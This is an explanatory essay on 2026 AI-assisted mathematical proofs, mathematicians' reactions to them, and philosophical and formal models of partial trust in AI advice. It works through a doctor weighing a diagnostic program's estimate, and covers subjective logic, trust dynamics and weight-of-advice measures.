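OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from 26 October, announced several mathematical results. One proves the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Another shows that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the type of theory physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object.

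A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any given size can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks that each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results, which is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

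Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept it. Two of these programs come with a proof that they can never accept a false proof, but that guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. Because of Gödel's second theorem, mathematicians could replace this assumption only with another one. People and machines therefore rely on the same kind of unproved assumption.

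These results show that machines can do at least most of the work of finding hard proofs, though some show it better than others. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and moving to one in which he might combine two ideas, and that Claude came up with an essential step near the end. That makes the Riemann proof a joint achievement of a person and a machine. The October release is better evidence of what machines can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that the release contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

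These proofs are consistent with Gödel's theorem, which guarantees only that some truths have no proof in a given system. But they remove much of the motivation for Penrose's argument, because finding them took the kind of mathematical insight he thought a program could not have.

### What the Fields medallists want from mathematics

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this use of AI in a joint statement published on 11 September 2026, before any of these proofs appeared. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, which is understanding.

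The proxy used to work because nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until they could go into a textbook. An AI system can deliver the solution without the rest of this process. The medallists fear that huge numbers of statements marked true or false could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also point out that years of training teach people to ask new questions as well as to produce answers.

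The Riemann proof shows how far apart a solution and an understanding of it can be. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 50 pages a day, it would take nearly 14 years to read. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

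Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the statement but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that many good mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He agrees that people learn from working on a problem, even if they fail. As a boy, he tried to prove part of Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He did not prove the theorem, but he discovered a pattern that holds for all powers, and understood it much better when he was later taught it in class.

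Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on results that none of them fully understands, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the aim but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of results. Both make fair points, but neither denies that something remains to be done after a proof is checked.

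### How a task is learned and how it is performed

Mathematicians will probably come to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true by working through the proof, but they won't learn from it how Claude found the proof. Füchslin and Flumini distinguish between explaining how to do something and explaining how to learn it. A parent who cannot explain how to ride a bicycle can still explain how to learn. Similarly, a company can write down exactly how it trained a model, including the data and the procedure for correcting errors, without being able to describe how the model carries out a task.

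Füchslin and Flumini set a demanding standard for describing how a task is performed. The description must use a shared language and be built from simpler parts according to rules. Anyone familiar with the subject must be able to check it, and each part must mean something in the subject. A neural network is a formal description, but it fails the last requirement because no single number in it refers to anything in the subject, such as a prime number or a patient. They call abilities without such a description "arational", which differs from "irrational" because an arational ability can work extremely well.

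By this standard, human mathematicians are arational too when they look for a proof. They guess a statement, sketch an argument, find a counterexample and revise the guess, without fixed rules and often without steps others could check. Only the finished proof meets the standard. Füchslin and Flumini concluded in 2022 that an artificial mathematician would also need arational abilities, and that deep neural networks would probably be at its core. They left open whether existing methods were good enough. The proofs of 2026 support their conclusion about networks.

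Even before those proofs appeared, language models had weakened the case for getting computers to prove interesting theorems by first understanding how people do it. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that has been trying this approach. In September 2026 he wrote that language models could clearly prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removed one of the main motivations for the work. He still thinks it is worth studying how people find proofs, a question the models' success has not answered.

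The table compares three abilities in these terms.

| Ability | Can anyone describe how to learn it? | Can anyone describe how it is performed? | Can anyone check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding a bicycle | Yes, most parents can | In part, with Polanyi's steering rule | Yes, at once |
| Finding a proof with a language model | Yes, its developers can | No | Yes, with a proof checker |
| Judging that a patient looks gravely ill | Roughly, as years of training and practice | Only in part, as a list of cues | Later, if anyone follows up the patient |

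Füchslin and Flumini argue that in data science a description of how a system learned is enough, though a description of how it works is desirable. This is easy to accept for mathematics, because a checker can test the finished proof, however strange the route to it. But in the emergency department, the doctor has to decide how far to trust the program while the man is waiting, before anyone can check whether she or the program is right.

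## What half-trust and half-doubt can mean

A doctor who must act before anyone can check a program's answer might say she half-trusts it. "Half-trust" has no settled definition in psychology or philosophy. In its broadest sense, it covers every state between full trust and full distrust, and these states can lead to quite different decisions.

### Six doctors and one patient

Imagine six doctors examine the man with the suspected bleed. Each puts the probability of a serious bleed at 60 per cent, while the program puts it at 5 per cent. Their hospital sends patients home if the probability is 10 per cent or lower. If it is above 10 but below 17 per cent, the threshold from the earlier example, the hospital still sends them home but asks them to return the next day for a blood test. From 17 to 40 per cent, it keeps them overnight. Above 40 per cent, a specialist examines the stomach with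 a camera the same night. All six doctors say they half-trust the program.

| What she means | How she uses the program's 5 per cent | What happens to the man |
|---|---|---|
| Its advice to send him home has an even chance of being right | She puts the probability of a serious bleed at 50 per cent | Camera examination tonight |
| She lacks good reasons to trust it or distrust it | She sets it aside and follows the hospital's rule for untested programs | A senior colleague examines him |
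| She trusts its arithmetic but distrusts its inputs | She adjusts it for the painkillers and gets about 14 per cent | Home, with a blood test tomorrow |
| She trusts it fully on bleeding and not at all on treatment | She accepts it | Home, with medicine that she chooses herself |
| She trusts it on condition of a check | She repeats his blood count in four hours | Home tonight if the count is steady |
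| She gives it half the weight | She averages it with her own 60 per cent and gets 32.5 | Overnight stay |

The doctor who adjusts for the painkillers assumes they triple the odds of a serious bleed. A probability of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19, so the new odds are 3 to 19, or 3 chances in 22.

Giving the program an even chance of being right does not change what the doctor does, because 50 and 60 per cent are both far above the level at which the hospital acts.

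The six would also respond differently to new information. A published record of the program's accuracy might persuade the doctor who had no reasons either way, but it would do little for the one who distrusts the inputs, because she wants a new field on the form. On a questionnaire, all six could still rate their trust as 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

### The gap between trust and distrust

Someone who says "I don't trust him" may mean that she distrusts him, or only that she has not made up her mind. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argues in *Trust, Distrust, and in Between* (2001) that distrust is more than the absence of trust. Both attitudes require reasons, and a person may be suspended between them because she does not have enough reasons for either. In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz gives the example of his colleagues, whom he neither trusts nor distrusts as financial planners.

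A doctor who has suspended judgment still has to decide what to do with her patient. According to Ullmann-Margalit, such situations call for a presumption, a default that stands until evidence overturns it, like the presumption of innocence in court. Some writers on trust almost take for granted that distrust is the more justifiable default. Ullmann-Margalit doubts this, partly because distrust has a hard and a soft form.

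In *Trust Out of Distrust*, Ullmann-Margalit explains hard and soft distrust with two well-known games. Hard distrust belongs to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by distrusting, whatever the other does. Soft distrust belongs to the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If p is the probability that the other hunter waits, waiting is worth 4p, so it is better whenever p is above 1/4. Two hunters who presumed distrust would both go after hares, even though each would gladly have cooperated.

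A diagnostic program has no interests, so the doctor is not playing a game against it. But her hospital must still decide whether to trust a new program by default. Distrust is not necessarily safer, because patients can also be harmed when doctors ignore good advice.

The philosopher Paul Faulkner objects that the gap appears only when we think of trust as trusting someone to do a particular task. Where trust is the background to a relationship, he argues, losing it leaves distrust. D'Cruz replies that this describes how trust ends, and that there can still be people we have never had reason to trust or distrust. Losing trust can also leave us without distrust. If the doctor learned that the program's good record came from patients with obvious diagnoses, she would lose her grounds for trusting it on hard ones, but she would not have found a fault in it.

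People who neither trust nor distrust someone often have to act anyway. MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As if trust*, describe Albert, whose roof leaks. A roofing firm wants part of its fee, thousands of pounds, in advance, and its online reviews are mixed. Albert has few reasons to trust the roofers, though he does not actively distrust them. If he pays because it is about to rain, his payment shows that he relies on them but not that he trusts them.

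### Mixed trust and trust limited to a task

Ullmann-Margalit also holds that nobody can trust and distrust the same person on the same matter at once. A mixture of trust and distrust towards one person must therefore involve more than one matter. Simpson (2023) observes in *The Value of Trust* that attitudes to politicians are mixed in this way. For example, a voter might trust a minister's competence but distrust her motives.

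A mixture of trust and doubt is most useful to someone who can tell which parts she trusts and which she doubts. A doctor who trusts the arithmetic but distrusts the inputs knows what to keep and what to correct. If she felt only a general unease, she might throw out a sound calculation along with the bad data.

Limiting trust to certain tasks also requires knowing where the limits are. D'Cruz points out that we can easily confine trust to a narrow area, but distrust tends to spread. Suppose a man offers to rewire a neighbour's house and she refuses because she thinks he overestimates his skill. She then has a reason to refuse his help with the plumbing, because he may not know his limits there either. The same reasoning applies to a program that gives a confident answer to a question it cannot handle. The error shows that the program is weak at that task and that it may give no warning when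 it reaches its limits.

### Degrees of trust and the place of checking

In *How much do you trust me?*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) argue that trust comes in degrees, because people gain and lose it gradually and trust some people more than others. Philosophers have mostly treated it as something a person either has or lacks. Loi and colleagues distinguish three quantities. Breadth is how many people someone trusts, scope is how many goals they trust a given person with, and intensity is how much they trust that person with a single goal. The doctor who trusts the program only on bleeding has trust of narrow scope but high intensity.

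In their account, the intensity of trust depends on how well someone expects her reliance to turn out and how much monitoring she plans to do. Monitoring means finding out whether the task is going well and stepping in if it is not. They count it only where it takes time or other resources, such as the three hours a week a professor spends supervising a student. If two doctors both expect the program to be right 90 per cent of the time, the one who rechecks every tenth patient trusts it more than the one who rechecks them all.

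Checking therefore reduces trust without ending it, but some philosophers see a sharper conflict between the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who trusts another person to drive straight home, then secretly follows the car the whole way. The trust seems to have gone by then. The philosopher Annette Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The encyclopedia accepts that very light monitoring probably does no harm, and that a parent can buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car and still trust the teenager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* suggests there may be a threshold beyond which more monitoring means less trust.

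Monitoring may help restore trust. After an affair, some couples agree that one partner may check the other's phone, then reduce the checks as confidence returns. *Monitoring and Institutional Trust Repair* (2026) defends some kinds of monitoring as a way to repair trust in institutions.

Whether the doctor trusts the program depends largely on when she checks its answers. If she confirms each answer before acting on it, she is relying mainly on her own check. If she acts on the answers and reviews a sample at the end of the month, today's patient is exposed to any error the program makes. She is then relying on something that could fail, which is what trust requires, even though she also monitors it.

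### Half-belief

Trust can also come and go with the setting. The philosopher H. H. Price described a similar state in *Half-Belief*, from his Gifford Lectures. One of his examples is a man who prays with reverence on Sundays but on most other days acts much like someone who does not believe in God. He isn't a hypocrite, because his feelings in church are genuine. Another is a man who avoids walking under ladders but goes under one without a qualm when he is about to miss a train.

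Price distinguishes half-belief from mild belief. A mild believer, such as someone who thinks a letter will probably arrive tomorrow, keeps the same moderate confidence unless new evidence appears. A half-believer's attitude changes with the circumstances even when the evidence stays the same. A doctor who half-trusts the program might follow it on quiet afternoons and ignore it at three in the morning, with no evidence that its accuracy depends on the hour. If she had found that it often missed something in patients who come at night, she would have good reason to trust it only during the day.

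Price judges how reasonable a belief is by its evidence and by its consistency with the person's other beliefs. A half-belief can have good evidence, as when people only half-believe that exercise is healthy. Half-belief seems inconsistent, but he thinks it can be useful, because many people can give up a deep conviction only by first half-believing the opposite. A doctor who has long distrusted computers may have to go through such a stage before she can use a good one.

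The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, explains such cases by treating belief as a set of dispositions. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so, to go there for a beer, to feel surprised if there is none, and so on. Someone with only some of these dispositions is in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel extends this in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* to people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but tend to act as if they assumed otherwise. A doctor would be in a similar state if she sincerely called the program reliable but ordered extra tests whenever it cleared a patient.

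Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that degrees of confidence are inadequate to describe these states. Rowbottom's *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief* (2007) replies that such a state may simply be a degree of belief that is very sensitive to context. The doctor's confidence in the program might be 0.9 in the afternoon and 0.5 at night. Her inconsistency could then still be described formally, since anyone with a full list of settings and probabilities could predict when she would follow the program. The list would be hard to complete, however, because her confidence might also depend on her mood.

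Rowbottom also warns against reading too much into a missing disposition. A skater who is sure the ice is dangerously thin may skate carefully but warn nobody, because he would enjoy seeing someone else fall in. Similarly, the doctor who orders extra tests may fully believe the program but fear a lawsuit.

### Doubting the answer, the program and oneself

A doctor can doubt a particular answer, the program in general, or her own ability to judge. If she doubts an answer because of the patient's painkillers, she should look at the patient again. If she doubts the program, she needs its results for many patients, because one patient's result is weak evidence. If she doubts herself, she could ask a colleague or check who was right when she and the program disagreed before.

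These doubts can have opposite effects, because a doctor who doubts herself has a reason to rely on the program more. Suppose the program is right about 90 patients in 100, and she doubts 6 of its 10 wrong answers and 18 of its 90 right ones. Of the 24 answers she doubts, 18 are right, or 75 per cent. She should therefore not reject an answer just because she doubts it, though it may still be worth checking all 24 to catch the 6 errors.

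Some philosophers call doubt the enemy of trust. Baghramian and Caprioglio Panizza (2022), in *Scepticism and the value of distrust*, agree that the two are in tension, but point out that we need to trust what others tell us only where some doubt remains, since with complete evidence we could do without trust. They value what David Hume called mitigated scepticism, a moderate doubt that makes people less dogmatic, but add that doubt needs justification just as belief does. They also note that accepting information involves trusting one's own faculties. A doctor who rejects the program therefore still has to trust her own eyes, memory and training.

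### Hidden errors and obvious errors

Suppose a program is right 99 times in 100 but nobody can spot its errors. The doctor knows that about 10 of its next 1,000 answers will be wrong, but she has no more reason to doubt one than another. Most of the six kinds of half-trust do not fit this program. Its answers are far more likely to be right than wrong, and its record gives her plenty of reason to trust it. She can't separate its good tasks from its bad ones or correct a known weakness, and she would learn nothing from checking its answers. She could give its answers half the weight, but unless her own judgement is also very good, that would probably add more errors than it removed.

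She can only follow all the answers or none, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which is better. If 99 of 100 answers are right, and following a right answer gains 1 while following a wrong one loses 200, then following them all gains 99 and loses 200, so the hospital would do better without the program.

Now suppose a program is right only 70 times in 100, but its errors are obvious, such as recommending a hundred times the normal dose of a drug. Before the doctor sees an answer, its chance of being right is 70 per cent. Once she has looked at it, she knows whether it is right, so the 70 per cent figure still describes the program but no longer that answer. Trust on condition of a check suits this program because the check takes only a glance. She can use the 70 good answers and work out the other 30 herself. If she instead gave each answer half the weight, she would sometimes average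 a sensible dose with a lethal one.

If an error could kill, she may reasonably prefer the program that is right 70 per cent of the time, although a single trustworthiness score based on accuracy would rank it far below the other program.

Errors in real programs are often hard to spot. Barot (2024), in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, warns that people cannot always reject even obvious errors, which is the minimum that human oversight requires. A language model may insert an invented name into an otherwise coherent passage, and a person would usually have to repeat the reasoning behind a numerical score to judge it. People who cannot evaluate an answer fall back on their own intuition or on a general rule of trusting or doubting the system. The diagnostic program's 5 per cent is similarly hard to evaluate. The figure does not look wrong, and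 finding a serious bleed in the man would not refute it, because one in twenty such patients should have one.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would say that the doctor cannot even half-trust the program. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Jones holds that we can trust only things that have wills. She allows for artificial agents but says that we can merely rely on machinery. A common test of trust is whether betrayal is possible. When an alarm clock breaks, its owner may be disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed her. Katherine Hawley's account leads to a similar conclusion. She holds that to trust people is to rely on them to meet a commitment, and a shelf or a clock makes no commitments.

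In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that to trust something, in one sense of the word, is to rely on it without asking whether it will hold. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it before each step. When she reaches firm ground and stops thinking about it, she trusts it. After an earthquake, people say they no longer trust the ground. They had made the ground part of how they act, so Nguyen compares their sense of betrayal to what people feel when their own memory fails.

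People can have such feelings about the ground, which nobody made, and a climber with an old rope needs to know how worn it is, whatever its manufacturer intended. Both examples count against the reply that these feelings are about the people who made the thing. Nguyen accepts that trust between people is another form of trust. The unquestioning form comes in degrees, since people can be more or less disposed to question something, and they can question it occasionally and still trust it. A doctor who checks every answer relies on the program without trusting it in this sense. If she stops questioning its answers, she does trust it, and she might not notice if a new version were worse.

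Even if the objection is right, all six kinds of half-trust still count as kinds of partial reliance. Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that things will go well, from affective trust, which includes the expectation that the other person *ought* to do what we rely on them to do. Only affective trust can be betrayed. The six doctors need only predictive trust. Each could say "rely on" instead of "trust" and treat the man in the same way.

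Trust in a program would lack the moral side of trust. A doctor who wrongly distrusts a colleague may owe him an apology, but she owes a program nothing if she wrongly overrules it. She can still have moral expectations of the people behind the program, and could rightly feel betrayed if the company promised to report faults and then hid one. D'Cruz observes that distrust of someone's goodwill usually extends to many areas, so the doctor would also have reason to be wary of the company's other products. Ullmann-Margalit argues that it makes sense to speak of distrusting an institution but not, strictly, of trusting one. If the same is true of companies, the doctor was only relying on this one before the cover-up, though she could distrust it afterwards.

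## Formal models and measurements of partial trust

The six doctors could all circle the same number on a questionnaire and still treat the man differently. Similarly, most mathematical models of trust reduce it to a number between 0 and 1, but 0.5 means something different in each model.

### A probability with a threshold

The sociologist Diego Gambetta proposed in 1988 that we trust people when we think they are likely enough to help us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them. This definition treats trust as a probability that we act on once it passes a threshold.

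The threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose a doctor gains 1 by following a right answer, loses L by following a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by ignoring the program. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected gain from following it is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is above L ÷ (1 + L). The threshold is 0.5 if L is 1, and 0.9 if L is 9. A doctor who puts the program's chance of being right at 0.8 should follow it in the first case but not in the second, although she trusts it equally in both. *And so, to Calculations* therefore separates how much trust someone has in a situation from how much the situation requires.

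This model captures the half-trust of the doctor who gives the program an even chance of being right, but it leaves out her reasons. That omission is the main objection Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) raise in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is going out with a young man from her brother's school. The father asks his son what the man is like, rather than how probable it is that he will attack her. Reasons matter for programs too. If a program is right only 70 per cent of the time because its data are out of date, the hospital can update them, but if the figure is the same because the company hides known faults, the hospital should find another supplier.

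The economist Oliver Williamson argued that if trust is only a probability, the word adds nothing to economics. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept the inference but deny that trust is only a probability. Marsh has similar doubts in *Can We See It?*, although he chose to represent trust as a number so that computers could use it. Their objection is good against a single probability but weaker against probability in general. A model could give the program a 95 per cent chance of being right about patients who take no painkillers and a 40 per cent chance for those who do. That would state one of the doctor's reasons exactly, but somebody would have to know the reason first.

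### Degrees of membership

In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced fuzzy sets, to which things can belong by degree. A man with thinning hair might belong to the set of bald men to degree 0.5. Counting his hairs would not tell us whether he is bald, because the word "bald" has no sharp boundary. A 0.5 probability that a man in a hat is bald describes uncertainty, which we can remove by asking him to take the hat off.

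To apply this to trust, someone has to choose a membership function. A hospital might decide that a program is trusted to degree 0 if a doctor rates it 2 out of 10 or lower and to degree 1 if the rating is 8 or higher, with the degree rising in a straight line between those ratings. A rating of 5 then gives (5 − 2) ÷ (8 − 2) = 0.5. In Zadeh's rules, "not" subtracts the degree from 1 and "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, so the statement "this program is trusted and not trusted" is true to degree 0.5, whereas probability theory gives any contradiction a probability of 0.

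Fuzzy sets suit a doctor who has only some of the dispositions of trust, such as the one who sincerely calls the program reliable but keeps ordering extra tests. They do not record how much evidence she has. No result could show that 0.5 was the wrong degree, because that degree follows from the hospital's choice of 2 and 8.

### Ignorance and a mixed record

A doctor who has never seen the program work and a doctor who has seen it fail half the time might both put its chance of being right at 0.5. Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed in the 1990s, keeps them apart. As Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, explains, an opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a base rate a, the probability one would assume without any evidence. After r successes and s failures:

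b = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

d = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

expected probability = b + a·u

With a base rate of 0.5, the two doctors start from the same expected probability, but ten further successes have very different effects.

| Program's record | b | d | u | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 10 right | 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.917 |
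| 60 right, 50 wrong | 0.536 | 0.446 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

A single number therefore cannot represent both states, because someone who knew only that each doctor started at 0.5 could not have predicted where they would end up.

The 2 in the formulas is the prior weight. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that a higher weight requires more evidence to reduce uncertainty by the same amount. With a weight of 20, ten successes would raise the first doctor only to 0.667 and the second to 0.538. A weight of 2 is usual, but a cautious hospital might reasonably think that ten right answers are too few to justify 0.917.

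Ordinary statistics can represent the same distinction. Jøsang shows that each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve giving the plausibility of every possible success rate. The curve is flat for the doctor without evidence and has a narrow peak at 0.5 for the one with 100 cases, with most of its area between 0.4 and 0.6. Subjective logic makes the lack of evidence easier to see and calculate with, but the full curve contains the same information.

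The method also has rules for second-hand opinions, including one that *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) calls discounting. Suppose a colleague's opinion of the program is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, which gives an expected probability of 0.85. A doctor whose belief in the colleague is 0.5 halves the first two figures, to 0.4 and 0.05, and counts the remaining 0.55 as uncertainty. Her expected probability is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.675, halfway between the base rate of 0.5 and the colleague's 0.85. Her doubts about the colleague make her less certain about the program without making her disbelieve in it.

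These calculations go wrong if people count the same evidence twice, as *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) points out. If two colleagues tell the doctor about the same ten successes and she treats them as twenty, her expected probability will be 0.955 when it should be 0.917. A tally of successes and failures also hides any pattern in them. The doctor would form the same opinion of a program that was right about 50 patients by day and wrong about 50 at night as of one that made 50 errors at random among 100 patients, although she could safely follow the first one by day. To represent trust limited to certain tasks, she would need a separate opinion for each task.

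Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tested subjective logic in a working system. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The system calculated their trust mostly from whether they accepted each answer and partly from their ratings, then compared it with a score for the chatbot's trustworthiness. If the two differed by more than 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the system reported that the person trusted the chatbot too much or too little.

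In all 15 sessions, the system first reported that the participant trusted the chatbot too little. The chatbot's score started at 0.925, its result on a general test of knowledge, while the participants' scores averaged 0.658, but these numbers came from unrelated scales. A single score also could not capture what participants said about their trust. For example, they tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions but not inaccurate answers to questions where the right answer was clear. Ding and colleagues conclude that such systems should compare the evidence behind the two scores, because the gap between them does not show which is wrong.

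### Trust that changes with each result

In subjective logic, the order of successes and failures makes no difference. People may react more strongly to recent results, and may lose trust faster than they gain it. A simple model can represent both. Suppose a doctor's trust rises by a tenth of its distance to 1 after each right answer, and falls by three tenths of its value after each wrong one. If her trust starts at 0.5, a right answer followed by a wrong one takes it to 0.55 and then 0.385. The same answers in reverse take it to 0.35 and then 0.415.

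Her trust will hover around 0.5 if the program is right three times out of four, because three small gains then balance one large loss. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, her trust will hover around 0.75. Someone can therefore have a trust score of 0.5 after seeing the program succeed three times as often as it failed.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible model of this kind, with one equation for good performance, another for bad, and limits that keep trust on the scale. The researchers fitted it to data from 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. They also grouped people whose trust responded in similar ways. Models for such groups could help a system estimate a person's trust without interrupting to ask. These models predict the level of trust but do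 not represent the person's reasons for it.

Other models have no intermediate levels. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats a person's trust in a robot as a state that is either high or low at any moment and cannot be observed directly. The chance of switching depends on her last decision, how the delivery went and how the robot responded to a failure. In this model, a value of 0.5 would mean she is equally likely to be in either state. A person who switches between the two resembles Price's half-believer, who prays on Sundays and forgets about God on Mondays. In principle, we could tell from her decisions which kind of model fits her. Someone who switches between states should hand deliveries to the robot in long runs, while someone with steady, moderate trust should alternate more irregularly.

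### When the question changes the answer

Sometimes people's trust depends on what a researcher has just asked them. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 per cent of Americans called President Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57 per cent did when asked about him after Vice President Al Gore. Gore's figure was 68 per cent when he came first and 60 per cent when he came second.

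Some psychologists fit such effects with the mathematics of quantum theory. Unlike Raikov and Pirani, they do not have to assume that anything quantum happens in the brain. They represent a person's attitude as an arrow, and each question as a pair of perpendicular axes for yes and no. The probability of a yes is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the yes axis. Answering turns the arrow onto the axis for that answer, so the next question starts with the arrow in a new position.

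Suppose the arrow representing a doctor's trust is at 45 degrees to the "I trust the program" axis and 15 degrees to the "I trust the company" axis, with 30 degrees between the two axes. The probability that she says she trusts the program is 50 per cent if she is asked about it first and 72 per cent if she is asked about it second. For the company, the probability is 93 per cent if she is asked about it first and 50 per cent if she is asked about it second. The model represents partial trust that is unsettled until someone asks about it, but it leaves out how much evidence she has.

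The quantum model also makes a testable prediction: the share of people who give the same answer to both questions should not depend on the order. In this example it is 75 per cent either way, and Zheng Wang and colleagues reported in 2014 that results from 70 national surveys fitted the prediction closely. But a simpler model makes the same prediction. Suppose that 40 per cent of people repeat their first answer, while the rest answer each question as they would if it came first. Clinton's figure after Gore would then be 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50, or about 57 per cent, and Gore's after Clinton about 61, both close to the poll. Order effects are a good reason to vary the order of questions about trust, but they are weak evidence that modelling trust requires quantum mathematics.

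### How far people move towards advice

Researchers can also avoid asking about trust and observe how advice changes an estimate. A person gives a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The doctor who averaged her own 60 per cent with the program's 5 per cent had a weight of 0.5. Another doctor, who distrusted the program's inputs and corrected its answer to about 14 per cent, had a weight of 0.84. The measure would rank the second doctor as more trusting, although she was correcting an error.

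People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Phoebe Bailey and colleagues put the average weight given to advice at about 0.4. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that the weight also depends on where people think the advice comes from. People who used a photograph to guess how heavy a stranger was gave advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 0.30 if they thought the same advice came from other people.

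The average weight people give to advice can hide differences in their behaviour. If six people in ten ignore the advice and four adopt it completely, the average is 0.4, even though nobody moved part of the way. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that such mixtures are common, and that people often keep their own estimate on one question and average on the next. Researchers who want to know whether people partly trust advice should therefore look at individual decisions.

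The measure can also miss some of what people learn from a machine. In *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies), Kyootai Lee and colleagues summarise six studies in which people rated companies' credit with help from an AI system. Participants made 30 decisions over three sessions and received feedback on their own accuracy and the system's. Over time, their first estimates moved closer to the system's, and they became more accurate. They also came to depend more on its advice, but their final answers usually stayed closer to their own first estimates.

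Suppose someone first rates a company 40, sees that the AI rates it 80, and settles on 55. Her weight of advice is 15 ÷ 40, or 0.375. Months later she starts at 60, sees 80 again and settles on 67.5. The weight is still 0.375, but her final rating is half as far from the AI's as before, because its earlier advice has already shaped her first estimate.

Participants who moved their estimates further towards the AI's made smaller errors, so most of them probably moved too little. Caution about machines is only part of the explanation, since people stayed slightly closer to their own estimates when the adviser was human. When the researchers also showed last year's credit score, people followed the AI more if that score was close to the AI's estimate, and tended to rely on their own judgement if the two conflicted.

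### Half model, half manager

A company can also fix the weight in advance. "50% Model + 50% Manager", a 1990 study by the marketing researchers Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, compared managers' forecasts of catalogue clothing sales and discount coupon use with those of statistical models. It recommended an equal mix of the two, which was more accurate than either alone.

The model and the manager had different strengths. A model weighs the same facts in the same way every time, while a manager may know that a colour has gone out of fashion. If a model forecasts 880 sales, a manager forecasts 1,100 and the true figure is 1,000, their average of 990 is off by only 10. When both err in the same direction, the average is still no worse than the less accurate forecast.

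This is the easiest kind of half-trust to formalise, because the combination rule is F = (H + A) ÷ 2, where H is the manager's forecast and A is the model's. The company can apply the rule without knowing how the manager reached her forecast or whether she trusts the model, but she must make her forecast before she sees the model's. If she had already moved her forecast 40 per cent of the way towards the model's, an equal mix would give the model 70 per cent of the weight.

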